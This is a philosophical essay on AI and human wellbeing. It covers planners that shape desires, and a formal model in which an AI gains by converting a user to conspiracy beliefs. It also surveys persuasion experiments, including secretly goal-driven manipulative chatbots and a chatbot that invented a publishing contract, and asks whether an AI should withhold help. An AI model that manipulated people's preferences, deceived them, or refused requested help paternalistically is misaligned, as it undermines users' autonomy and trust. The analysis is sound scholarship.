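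In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes a group of Indian women who had taken part in a government programme meant to make them question their situation. When someone asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform people's wishes for their own lives, and that a theory based on preferences gives us no way to criticize the result.

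An objective-list theorist can say that food and education were good for such women all along, whether or not they wanted them. Adaptive preferences were among the problems that led Arneson to give up his desire theory. But lists don't avoid the problem completely, because the people who write them may also have adapted to their circumstances. Robeyns points out that when a deprived group chooses its own list democratically, it may leave off whatever it has learned to think of as out of reach. Philosophers who compose lists from their intuitions might make the same mistake, even if they aren't deprived themselves.

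### Whose desires has poverty changed?

Adaptation is real, but it is hard to say how common it is. Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt found signs of it in a study of British people born in 1970. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in education chose to do so. David Clark, writing about poor countries, thought the evidence gave only limited support to the idea that people adapt.

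Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in good ones. An observer would have to know a lot about a person to apply this definition. Suppose a girl leaves school at sixteen to work in a shop. An observer might blame low ambition when in fact she can't afford the bus fare. She might want an education but care more about feeding her brothers. Or she might be doing well in a way that the observer, who comes from a different class, fails to recognize. Khader warns against all three mistakes, and recommends that anyone who suspects an adaptive preference discuss it with the people concerned and look for a remedy with them.

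A planner might skip the discussion. Mozaffar Qizilbash's *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* examines theories that deal with adaptation by counting only informed or rational desires. He argues that the stricter the conditions, the more these theories encourage policies that override what people actually want. He also thinks that highly idealized preferences can't guide a planner in practice, because nobody can tell what they are. A superintelligence might be able to tell, which would remove the practical difficulty but increase the danger of paternalism. List theorists face this danger too, because a planner that explains every refusal as an adaptation will never learn from a refusal that its list is wrong.

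### A town raised to love mathematics and music

In the opposite case, circumstances are good and the planner has decided what people should want. Suppose a superintelligence runs a new town and accepts a list of goods that includes knowledge and achievement. It decides that mathematics and music offer plenty of both. The nurseries have counting games and child-sized cellos, and the heroine of the funniest cartoon is a geometer. Football is legal, but the pitch is a long bus ride away and nobody has organized a league. The AI never punishes anyone or lies. By the age of twenty, nine in ten residents have chosen a life of mathematics or music, and most of them say they can't imagine a better one.

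Ivo is one of the cellists. The planner gave him only the desire to play. He practises for hours because he loves it, so his playing is his own achievement, and he has worked out for himself why the harmonies in a Bach suite move as they do. He approves of his life on reflection, so it meets even the strictest endorsement constraint.

Hooker would say that Ivo lacks autonomy if the planner controls his choices by controlling his values. But every child gets values from somewhere. Johann Sebastian Bach wrote keyboard pieces to teach his eldest son, Wilhelm Friedemann, who became a composer too. Few people would say the son's music wasn't his own. If the planner had stayed out of Ivo's upbringing, Ivo would have picked up his desires from neighbours and advertisements instead.

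A desire theorist who had to choose a child's desires would have reason to choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2017) opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose love for Catherine wrecks several lives and dominates his own long after she has died. A guardian who cared only about satisfying desires would have raised him to want walks on the moor, which he could easily have had. A list theorist can object that a great love may be worth some frustration, and that walks are a poor substitute for it. The theorist will find it harder to object to Ivo's town, where people love things worth loving and mostly get them.

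Connie Rosati describes the task the planner has taken over. Because people have limited time and money, they cannot satisfy all their preferences, so they have to arrange them into a coherent, stable and attractive set of aims. Ivo has such aims, but the town did much of the arranging before he was old enough to try.

### Four tests for shaping desires

Every upbringing shapes desires, so philosophers need a way to tell acceptable shaping from unacceptable shaping. It helps to compare the town with ordinary schooling, advertising, and a nastier version of the town in which a hidden device gives babies a burst of pleasure whenever they hear a cello.

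John Christman's test is roughly that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject the process that produced it, supposing she knew about that process and could reflect on it without distortion. If Ivo read the planner's records at thirty, he might laugh about the little cellos, but learning about the device could make him wonder whether he likes music at all. Most adults accept that school taught them to enjoy reading, but someone who discovers that she prefers a brand of cereal because of a cartoon she saw at four may be annoyed enough to switch.

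However, the planner also shaped how Ivo feels about being shaped. Perhaps he came to believe from the cartoons that a carefully planned childhood is the best present anyone can receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general objection: if manipulation can corrupt a desire, it can also corrupt the person's judgement of that desire, and checking that judgement requires a further judgement. Christman's requirement that reflection be undistorted is meant to stop this regress. But it is hard to say whether being brought up to approve of one's upbringing counts as a distortion, since most happy children are brought up that way.

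Nussbaum and Khader look mainly at what people end up wanting. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she identifies them using her list of central capabilities. This explains what is wrong with a girl's learned indifference to school better than Christman's test does, because the girl might accept the process that made her indifferent. On this approach, advertising bicycles would be acceptable but advertising cigarettes would not. Loving the cello conflicts with nobody's basic flourishing, so on Khader's definition it isn't an adaptive preference even if the device caused it. Nussbaum has a stronger objection to the device because her list includes being able to reflect critically on how to live, but that objection would be weak if the device left this ability intact.

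Another test is whether people can change their minds. To become a carpenter at thirty, Ivo would need to have heard of carpentry, to be able to learn it without giving up too much, and to be capable of asking whether music is worth his time. Schools do well on this test if they teach children to criticize what they learn. Most advertisements leave people free to reconsider, although cigarette advertisements promote an addictive product, which makes reconsidering harder. The town could pass if carpenters visited the school and somebody started a football league. The hidden device does worse, because Ivo wouldn't know there was anything to reconsider.

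Whether another agent intended the result is a poor test, though some people think it is the real trouble. By that test, the town is wrong, but so are Bach's lessons and every school, and a slum whose children learn to want nothing is acceptable as long as nobody planned it. Intention matters more when the agent can keep adjusting its methods. Parents who want their child to become a cellist often fail. If Ivo had hated the cello at five, the AI would have tried another teacher, then another cartoon, and would have kept finding new methods. So he would have become a cellist whatever he had been like, much as Lena would have ended up in research if a planner had kept raising its offers.

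| Kind of shaping | Would the person accept the process? | Is the result good? | Can the person revise it? | Did someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo's town | probably, but the town also taught him to | yes | if it keeps other lives open | yes |
| Ordinary schooling | mostly | usually | yes, if it teaches criticism | yes, with limited control |
| Advertising | sometimes | depends on the product | usually | yes, with limited control |
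| Hidden pleasure device | probably not | possibly | hardly, while it stays secret | yes |

The most useful test for a powerful planner seems to be whether people have room to revise what they want, because that room still helps if the planner's list of what is good for them is wrong. People in a town raised on a bad list could notice and do something else. This works best if the planner also publishes its records, so that people can judge how they were raised instead of having to imagine it. Neither condition would stop a superintelligence that could offer every way out and correctly predict that almost nobody would take one. It could at least raise children to be curious about several kinds of life, though fewer would become excellent cellists.

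### A system that gains by changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an AI can end up changing what people want just by trying to satisfy them, even without a list of goods to promote. Designers usually train AI systems as if a person's preferences never changed. In their model, the person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both the outside world and θ. The person's reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, scores every action, and the same action can score differently under a different θ.

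Suppose the system tries to please the person at each moment, as he is at that moment. Its total over H steps is then

R<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ₁</sub>(step 1) + … + R<sub>θ_{H−1}</sub>(step H−1).

Carroll and colleagues apply this to Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the system's two options compare as follows.

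| Steps | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. If the original Bob scored all ten steps, the total would be −1,000. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than the system could ever get without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

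The numbers alone don't show that Bob has been wronged. The same numbers would fit Ines's piano lessons, since she hated the early ones and was later glad of them. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

They compare eight goals that a designer might choose, and find problems with all of them. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences can trap him in them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the system will keep him that way, and will even convert him back if he recovers. Scoring everything by his final preferences gives the system more freedom to manipulate him, since it can shape the preferences it is scored by. Planning just one step ahead doesn't help either, because the system is rewarded for clickbait immediately and the user's disappointment comes later.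 Using the preferences he would have had if the system had done nothing rules out helping him to improve on them, and can still reward influence he would regret.

A planner with an objective list is like a designer who picks one reward function as correct and scores every step by it. Such a planner can't raise its score by making people easier to please, so it has no reason to convert Bob. But Carroll and colleagues show that a planner with a fixed standard can still gain by changing someone's preferences when the change leads to outcomes that score well. In Ivo's town, for example, the planner keeps the same list and changes the residents until they fit it.

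The most cautious of the eight goals permits a policy only if, in every state of mind they might reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This would protect Bob, because his original self objects. It would also stop Ines's piano lessons if her six-year-old self rated the whole course of lessons below a childhood without a piano. In many cases, doing nothing is the only policy this goal permits.

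Later work has mostly accepted that AI systems will influence preferences and tried to limit that influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern how people's preferences develop. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and want changes in any of these to be coherent, grounded in knowledge and endorsed on reflection. They also point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. Their criteria resemble Christman's test, so they have the same problem when the system itself has produced the endorsement.

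*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes one version of this problem as "preference laundering", in which a personalized system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, where changing circumstances and social networks also affect what people come to value.

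### How far do today's systems move people?

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much AI systems influence people, although most measure opinions, which are probably easier to change than what a person loves. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on political issues. A conversation shifted opinions by an average of about nine points on a hundred-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade increased the effect much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

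Voters are harder to persuade when they already know the candidates well. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), first with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a hundred-point scale. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about ten points.

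Some persuasion leaves people better informed. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Someone who learned how the chatbot had changed her mind would find arguments she could check, so this kind of influence does well on Christman's test.

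Other influence works without people noticing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. Some participants wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. These participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. This suggests that publishing the planner's records may not be enough to protect Ivo.

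Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) studied more clearly harmful manipulation. They asked 233 people to make financial and emotional decisions with help from an AI that was either neutral or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. In the financial decisions, 62% of people using the basic manipulative version moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those using the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The decisions were hypothetical, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out such tactics during the conversation, and tests whether this helps by measuring shifts in people's beliefs. A warning about a particular sentence as it appears might work better than a general warning about bias.

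There is less evidence about desires and life plans. The warmer chatbots in the British companionship trial did increase users' demand for them. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes, some about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of those who discussed such problems later reported following its advice. Two or three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Following career advice for a few weeks is also a much smaller change than adopting a new ambition.

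*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives an example of a larger change. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts, wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place where he could sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's offices in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

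Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, which means facing the decision as one's own, and drifting into it. An AI that makes one future seem realistic and lets others drop out of view can leave people drifting while they think they are opting. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly worry that professionals who use AI for advice may not notice their values shifting. They suggest adding some friction to the choices, so that people stop and think before they accept a recommendation.

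A single case can't show how often chatbots change people's ambitions, and the guard's chatbot doesn't seem to have had a plan for him. The longest follow-up in the experiments was only about two months, whereas Ivo's planner could influence him from birth.

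## What can people achieve when machines do everything better?

The AI planner that brought Ivo up to love the cello could also play it better than he ever will, and could prove the theorems that his neighbours spend their lives working on. An AI with these abilities might force nobody and leave everyone's desires alone, yet do so much for people that they had nothing left to do. Whether they could still achieve anything depends on what counts as an achievement.

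### Why difficulty matters

The most developed account is in Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford explains in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an achievement is a process that ends in a product. The process has to be difficult for the person, and she has to bring the product about competently. Tying your shoelaces is not an achievement if you find it easy, but it is one for Jim, who has only one arm. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the summit isn't. Someone who works very hard with no idea what he is doing doesn't meet the competence condition, but an achievement can still involve luck, as the development of penicillin did.

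An achievement can be valuable even if its product isn't. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, so Bradford explains the value of the climb by appealing to perfectionism about value, the view that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. (Raz's political perfectionism is a separate view, about what states may do.) Competence exercises reason, and difficulty exercises the will, which Bradford thinks earlier perfectionists overlooked. So on her view, difficulty is good in itself, though a valuable product can make an achievement even better.

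This seems to give you a reason to wash your clothes by hand. Bradford replies that people do choose such tasks in their spare time, baking bread or brewing beer when they could easily buy better. It still makes sense to use the washing machine, because you have more valuable achievements to spend the time on. Home baking is an encouraging example for anyone worried about AI, since people do it even though somebody else has always made better bread.

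If difficulty is a matter of effort, we need to know how to measure effort. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, distinguishes the total physical and mental energy a person spends from the share of her available energy she spends. Suppose a nine-year-old girl and Michael Phelps each use 60 units of energy to swim a kilometre. If she has 100 units available and he has 300, she uses 60% of her energy and he uses 20% of his. Von Kriegstein thinks the share matters more, which explains why the swim is more of an achievement for her. The total matters indirectly, because spending more energy usually improves the chance of success.

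On his view, effort adds nothing to a person's achievement if she believes that it makes no difference to her chances of success. For example, if she keeps working on a method after deciding that it will fail, the extra work adds nothing to her eventual achievement. Because this condition depends on what she believes, just learning from a machine that it can do her job for her may reduce her achievement.

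In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) objects that difficulty doesn't always add value. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, then to London, and writes masterpieces. His sister Judith does housework, marries against her will, and writes middling sonnets in the little time she has. Because Judith faces more obstacles, Bradford's account implies that her achievement has more essential value than William's, and more than it would have had if she had shared his advantages and written better poems. Hirji finds this hard to accept because, although Judith has shown remarkable determination, her circumstances have kept her from achieving what she could have as a poet.

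Hirji's other example is a violinist who has practised a very difficult piece for months and then plays it with ease. Bradford can say that the violinist's training was the achievement. But if he injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have done all the training and still seem to have achieved less. Hirji concludes that an achievement tests the limits of some human capacity, which may be the will or musical or creative ability.

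Her point about Judith seems right, and it is useful for designing a machine meant to help people achieve things. Some of Judith's difficulties are part of writing poetry, such as finding the right word, while others just keep her from writing. A machine that did her housework would let her put more effort into her sonnets, but if it wrote the sonnets for her, it would take away the difficulties that would have made writing them an achievement.

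### The achievement gap

Employers introduce machines mainly to save money, so they have little reason to care which difficulties the machines remove. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that automation can take away much of what people achieve at work, even if they keep their jobs. Drawing partly on Bradford, they judge an achievement by four conditions, none of which is decisive alone.

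The first is the value of the output. A mechanic who services the robots in a car factory does necessary work, but his predecessors built the cars. Danaher and Nyholm compare him to a touring musician's road crew, who support the performance but don't perform.

A second condition for achievement is that the person's own actions play a significant part in causing the output, without too much luck. When a robot welds a car, the workers who used to do the welding no longer cause that result. Even the people in charge of a machine can contribute too little to what it produces. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could take credit for the program but hardly for its individual moves, because it worked out its own strategy.

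Achievements also tend to be greater when they take more effort, time and attention, and automation exists largely to reduce all three. An Uber driver doesn't have to search for passengers or plan a route. He may object that he now works longer hours to earn a living. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort, time or attention doesn't add to an achievement if it is arbitrary, or if it goes into producing something less valuable.

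Automation barely affects the last condition, voluntariness. Many people already have little choice about where they work. And an amateur who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, much as Ines did when her parents made her compete.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that this argument supports only the weak conclusion that automation will remove some achievements. The stronger conclusion, that people will achieve less at work overall, needs the further premise that automation destroys more opportunities for achievement than it creates, and Scripter describes ways it might create them. He also finds warehouse workers an odd example of threatened achievement, because a worker who has to follow an algorithm's route around the shelves has mainly lost autonomy.

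Scripter's reply works well for today's machines, which leave some tasks for people, but less well for a superintelligence, which could do the new tasks better too. People would then keep paid work mostly where customers cared who did it, as they might with a wedding singer or a priest.

### Three kinds of loss

The phrase "achievement gap" covers several distinct losses. Suppose Marta translates Polish novels into English. Her publisher might give the next novel to a machine and dismiss her. It might keep her on to check the machine's drafts, in which she changes one comma a page. Or she might translate the novel herself, as well as she ever has, but the machine's version is better and nobody wants to read hers.

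| What happens | What Marta does | On Bradford's account | On Danaher and Nyholm's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine does the task | nothing | no achievement | no achievement |
| Her contribution becomes trivial | checks drafts | little or none, because checking is easy | little, because she causes little of the result at little cost |
| Her success no longer matters to anyone | translates the whole novel | still an achievement, minus any value the book had for readers | a lesser achievement, because the output has less value |

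If nobody reads Marta's translation, she has still exercised her will and her skill as much as ever. But she used to translate so that English readers could enjoy the novel, and she can't sensibly do it for that reason when they already have a better version. Scripter reports that Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther call this a "striving gap", because people lose the chance to aim rationally at a valuable result. Marta can still translate for the sake of doing it well, but she may not find that enough, just as a doctor might not enjoy correctly diagnosing patients whom another doctor had already cured.

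In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines an extreme form of this loss, a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it. People could take up sport, art and conversation, and teach their children to value them. He is more concerned with "deep redundancy", in which people no longer need to make an effort to improve themselves. Tiny robots could get you fit while you slept, and brain editing could teach you a language without lessons. Marta could then no longer justify translating as a way to improve her Polish.

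Deep redundancy would not make every effort pointless. By von Kriegstein's test, someone who jogs only to be healthy is wasting her effort once she knows that robots would make her just as healthy overnight. Someone who wants to run a marathon is not wasting hers, because her aim includes running it herself, and no robot can do that for her. People can have plenty of aims like that, but they may not be able to adopt one just because their old aim has become pointless.

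Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of purpose, and that people could find meaning in loving what is good without producing any of it. An AI could also design challenges for them, though it is unclear how much chosen difficulties are worth. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against one another, so we can't tell whether they would make up for the lost purpose. A list theorist has the same difficulty because she counts pleasure and achievement as separate goods.

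### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any human player, but people have not lost interest in chess. Chess.com had 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are surely inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* drove much of the growth. But a television series could hardly have persuaded millions of people to take up chess if machine superiority made it pointless.

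The best players have also improved. By computer measures, the 2021 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi was among the most accurate ever played. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, so they were not just copying the machine. They clearly did some copying, though, because Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the opening, the part of the game that is easiest to prepare in advance.

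Lee Sedol is the best-known exception. He had won 18 world titles when AlphaGo beat him by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, telling reporters that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm treat his despair as a sign of what other workers may lose. There is no reason to doubt his explanation, although he retired at 36, an age at which most Go professionals are past their best.

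Lee had the unusual aim of being the best Go player there was. Only one person at a time could achieve that, and since AlphaGo nobody can. A player ranked four-thousandth in the world has always known that others are better, and she can still achieve her aim of beating her opponent. If most people's ambitions are like hers, machines that outdo everyone will disappoint fewer people than Lee's case suggests.

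Chess and Go are favourable cases, however. Neither game was ever useful in the way that medicine is, so machines could not make the players less useful. Tournaments also forbid players to consult a computer during a game, and players regard doing so secretly as cheating. But it would be seriously wrong for a hospital to ban its best diagnostic program so that doctors could keep making diagnoses themselves.

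### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics lies somewhere between the two. Mathematicians enjoy solving problems, but they also want the answers. Their most famous open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organizations behind Lean confirmed the next day that it was correct.

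Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's statement about how they did it. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that worked in a simpler setting. He then guided the work to a situation similar enough for the same tricks to apply. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, would astonish mathematicians. His timeline of the advances that led to the proof covers about six weeks.

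Alpöge therefore seems to have achieved something, though less than he would have by proving the hypothesis alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it without him and that his guidance was considerable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean organizations congratulated him "on this achievement". By Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, the output was enormously valuable and he played a significant part in causing it, at least until the last stretch. He did much more than follow orders. But with a better model, the next mathematician in his position might not have to choose the approach, and might contribute only the question.

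This had already happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic describes an earlier result that Claude found by accident after someone asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not yet do. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand what was new.

Understanding may be the largest part of what is left for people to achieve. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have traditionally earned their place by producing new mathematics, and that producing it may no longer be much of a bottleneck. He compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37, a move against Lee Sedol that hardly any human would have considered. Alpöge released no readable explanation with his proof. Landymore reports that, by Alpöge's account, a written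 version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the proof massively.

Mathematicians say similar things about another result of Alpöge's, the construction of an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. One told Quanta Magazine that "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer" if AI had not discovered it. Another, Abouzaid, said the effort to understand the proof had only begun.

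An AI that can find such proofs may soon explain them better than any mathematician, so mathematicians may lose even the work of explaining them. But nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf, any more than Priya's teacher could understand the seasons for her. Working through a machine's proof can be extremely difficult, so it can be a real achievement. It is still a different achievement from discovering the proof, and many people became mathematicians to discover things. Alpöge himself wrote of losing "a principal guiding light", though he believes something far greater is beginning. Yates compares the loss to waking up to find that a mountain you have always seen from your bedroom window has disappeared.

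### When a machine should hold back

A benevolent machine that counts achievement as part of wellbeing can deprive people of that part by helping them. Achievement requires succeeding at something difficult, and people can't do that if the machine makes the task easy or does it for them. The machine therefore has a reason to withhold help. The usual worry about paternalism is that it does too much for people, whereas this machine would be protecting their good by doing too little.

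To see how strong that reason is, suppose Farida, a biochemist, has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a year. She will find it in ten years if nobody interferes. An AI could publish the cure tonight. If it waits, she will have one of the great achievements of the century, but 10,000 people will die in the meantime.

Suppose, generously, that her discovery would be worth as much as everything a hundred ordinary people achieve in their lives, and that each patient who dies had half a lifetime of achievements still to come. Waiting would then gain 100 lifetimes' worth of achievement and lose 5,000. Even an agent that cared only about achievement would publish the cure tonight, and one that also cared about the patients' friendships and pleasures would have far more reason to.

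The same calculation gives a disturbing result when the disease is rare. If it killed ten people a year, waiting would lead to a hundred deaths and destroy only 50 lifetimes' worth of achievement to gain 100, so an agent that counted only achievement would let the patients die. Counting other goods can reverse this result. If achievement makes up a fifth of what is good in a life, each death destroys the equivalent of two and a half lifetimes' worth of achievement, and a hundred deaths destroy 250. The result also depends heavily on the extravagant value assigned to the discovery. If the discovery is worth one ordinary lifetime of achievement, which is still generous for a single success, then saving one patient is worth more, at two and a half.

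Most people would think that the patients have a claim to be saved and that Farida has no claim to go on being needed, so they would not want to weigh her loss against the patients' gain. Bradford agrees that obligations to other people often give us stronger reasons than achievement does. Farida would presumably agree too, because for twenty years she has wanted people to stop dying. If she would rather they kept dying until she could save them herself, it is hard to see why a benevolent machine should act on that preference.

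Waiting would also require the AI to deceive Farida for ten years. If she knew that it had the cure, she would no longer believe that her work made any difference to whether patients got one, so by von Kriegstein's test the work would add nothing to her achievement. If she ever found out, she would learn that 10,000 people had died so that she could keep working on a cure.

If the AI publishes the cure, she keeps what she discovered along the way but loses the success she was working towards. At fifty, she may find it as hard to start again as Wall's farmer does. The AI could reduce the loss by telling her first and showing her how close she was. It could not offer her another disease to cure, because the same argument would apply to that one. The argument also applies to safer bridges, cheaper energy and better crops. The more an achievement would benefit other people, the stronger the reason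 for the machine to produce the result first. If valuable results make achievements greater, as Danaher and Nyholm hold, some of the greatest human achievements would be among the first that machines take over.

Hugo is retired and has spent two winters building a clock. It loses 24 minutes a day, and he can't work out why. The AI can see that he has cut one wheel with 59 teeth instead of 60. Nobody else is waiting for the clock, and Hugo could buy a more accurate one for ten pounds. If the AI tells him, he will have a working clock tonight but will lose the chance to find the fault himself. The AI should probably keep quiet. It doesn't need to deceive him, because even if Hugo knows that the AI has the answer, he still aims to find the fault himself, and he can do that only through his own effort.

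The case is harder if Hugo gives up and asks for the answer. The AI could offer a hint first, as a good tutor might. But if he insists and the AI refuses purely because it thinks he would be better off finding the fault himself, it may be treating him paternalistically. Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions as well as acts, and Hugo has not agreed to let the AI decide how he spends his third winter. So achievement gives the AI a good reason not to volunteer help, but a much weaker reason to refuse a request. Hugo could strengthen that second reason by asking the AI in advance not to tell him, as some people ask their friends not to reveal the end of a film.

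Mathematicians can't protect their problems so easily, because others can work on the same ones. Landymore reports that Alessandro Masullo had worked for over a decade on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge's announcement forced him to release it early. According to Mowshowitz, the manuscript is 940 pages long, and Masullo describes it as far from ready. He may still finish it, and others may learn a great deal from it, but it can't be the first proof.

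Other people wanted that proof, though no one's life depended on it, and mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis was true. Suppose a thousand mathematicians agree to ask an AI to leave some other famous problem alone, but one who never joined the agreement asks for the answer. If the AI tells her and she publishes it, the others lose their chance to be first. If it refuses, she may die without knowing. Her claim is much weaker than a patient's, but the AI can't dismiss it as easily as it could if the only person waiting for the answer were the one trying to find it.

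## Do games and chosen difficulties yield real achievement?

If mathematicians ask an AI to leave a famous problem to them, they are treating mathematics partly as a game. They want the answer, but they have ruled out the quickest way to get it. People could do the same with almost anything machines do better, such as building houses. Whether they would achieve anything depends on what a game is and why playing one is good for the player.

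### Suits's definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of things that have no common definition, only a family resemblance. But Bernard Suits defined games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which the New Statesman (2019) describes as an affectionate parody of a Platonic dialogue. Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who has played games all summer and would rather starve than give them up.

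Suits's short definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has three parts, which golf illustrates:

- The player has a goal that makes sense apart from the game. In golf, it is to get a ball into a hole in the ground.
- Rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
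- The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. The golfer puts up with clubs and bunkers because she wants to play golf.

The last part excludes people who do things the hard way because they have no choice. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

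Suits thought that in a utopia where everyone had whatever they needed, people would mainly play games. One of his utopians builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games is the supreme good. That doesn't follow, because his utopians could also fall in love or listen to music. Even if games were all they had left to do, that wouldn't make games better than what they had lost.

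Suits also urged people to start designing games now to prevent boredom later. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher's blog, discusses Christopher Yorke's complaint that Suits never makes clear what those games would be like. That would make Suits's ideal hard to work towards.

### Why difficulty might be good

Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult, though he rejects the claim that games are the supreme good. One reason is that difficulty seems to explain which successes count as achievements and which achievements are greater. For example, building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. His other reason starts from the experience machine, whose users never really accomplish anything. He thinks they lack a rational connection to reality. This connection consists of knowledge, in which a person's beliefs fit the world,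 and achievement, in which she makes the world fit her aims by more than luck.

Hurka offers a rough way to score achievements by their complexity. Each goal a person reaches earns one point, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose Elif climbs a mountain by crossing a glacier and then a ridge, and each crossing requires two smaller successes, such as finding a safe snow bridge. The four smallest goals earn 1 point each, the glacier and the ridge earn 3 each, and the summit earns 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would earn only 7. If a storm turns Elif back just below the top, she loses the summit's 7 points and keeps 10. Reaching the summit by helicopter might earn a single point.

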